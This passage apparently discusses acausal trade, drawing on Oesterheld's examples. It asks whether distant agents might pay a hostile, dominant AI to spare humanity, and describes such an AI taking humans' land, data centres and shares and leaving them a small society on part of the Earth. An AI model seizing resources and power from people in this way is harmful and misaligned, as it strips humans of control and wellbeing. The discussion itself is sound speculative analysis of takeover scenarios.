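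Distant friends of humanity might persuade the AI to spare us by making some of what it wanted in their own part of the universe. But they could usually do more good with the same resources at home. For example, they could support a million flourishing people themselves instead of making paperclips to persuade a hostile AI to support a million here. The trade would make sense only if the AI wanted very little in return or if they had already done most of what they wanted at home. Oesterheld's examples are of the second kind. An agent that has nearly finished reducing suffering in its region gives up 1 unit of further progress to produce 100 units of what others value.

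What humans received would also depend on what distant agents valued. Oesterheld's example of something worth creating for these agents is a society whose members live happily, make art, do science and trade. A dominant AI could give humans such a society on a small part of the Earth's surface after taking their land, data centres and shares.
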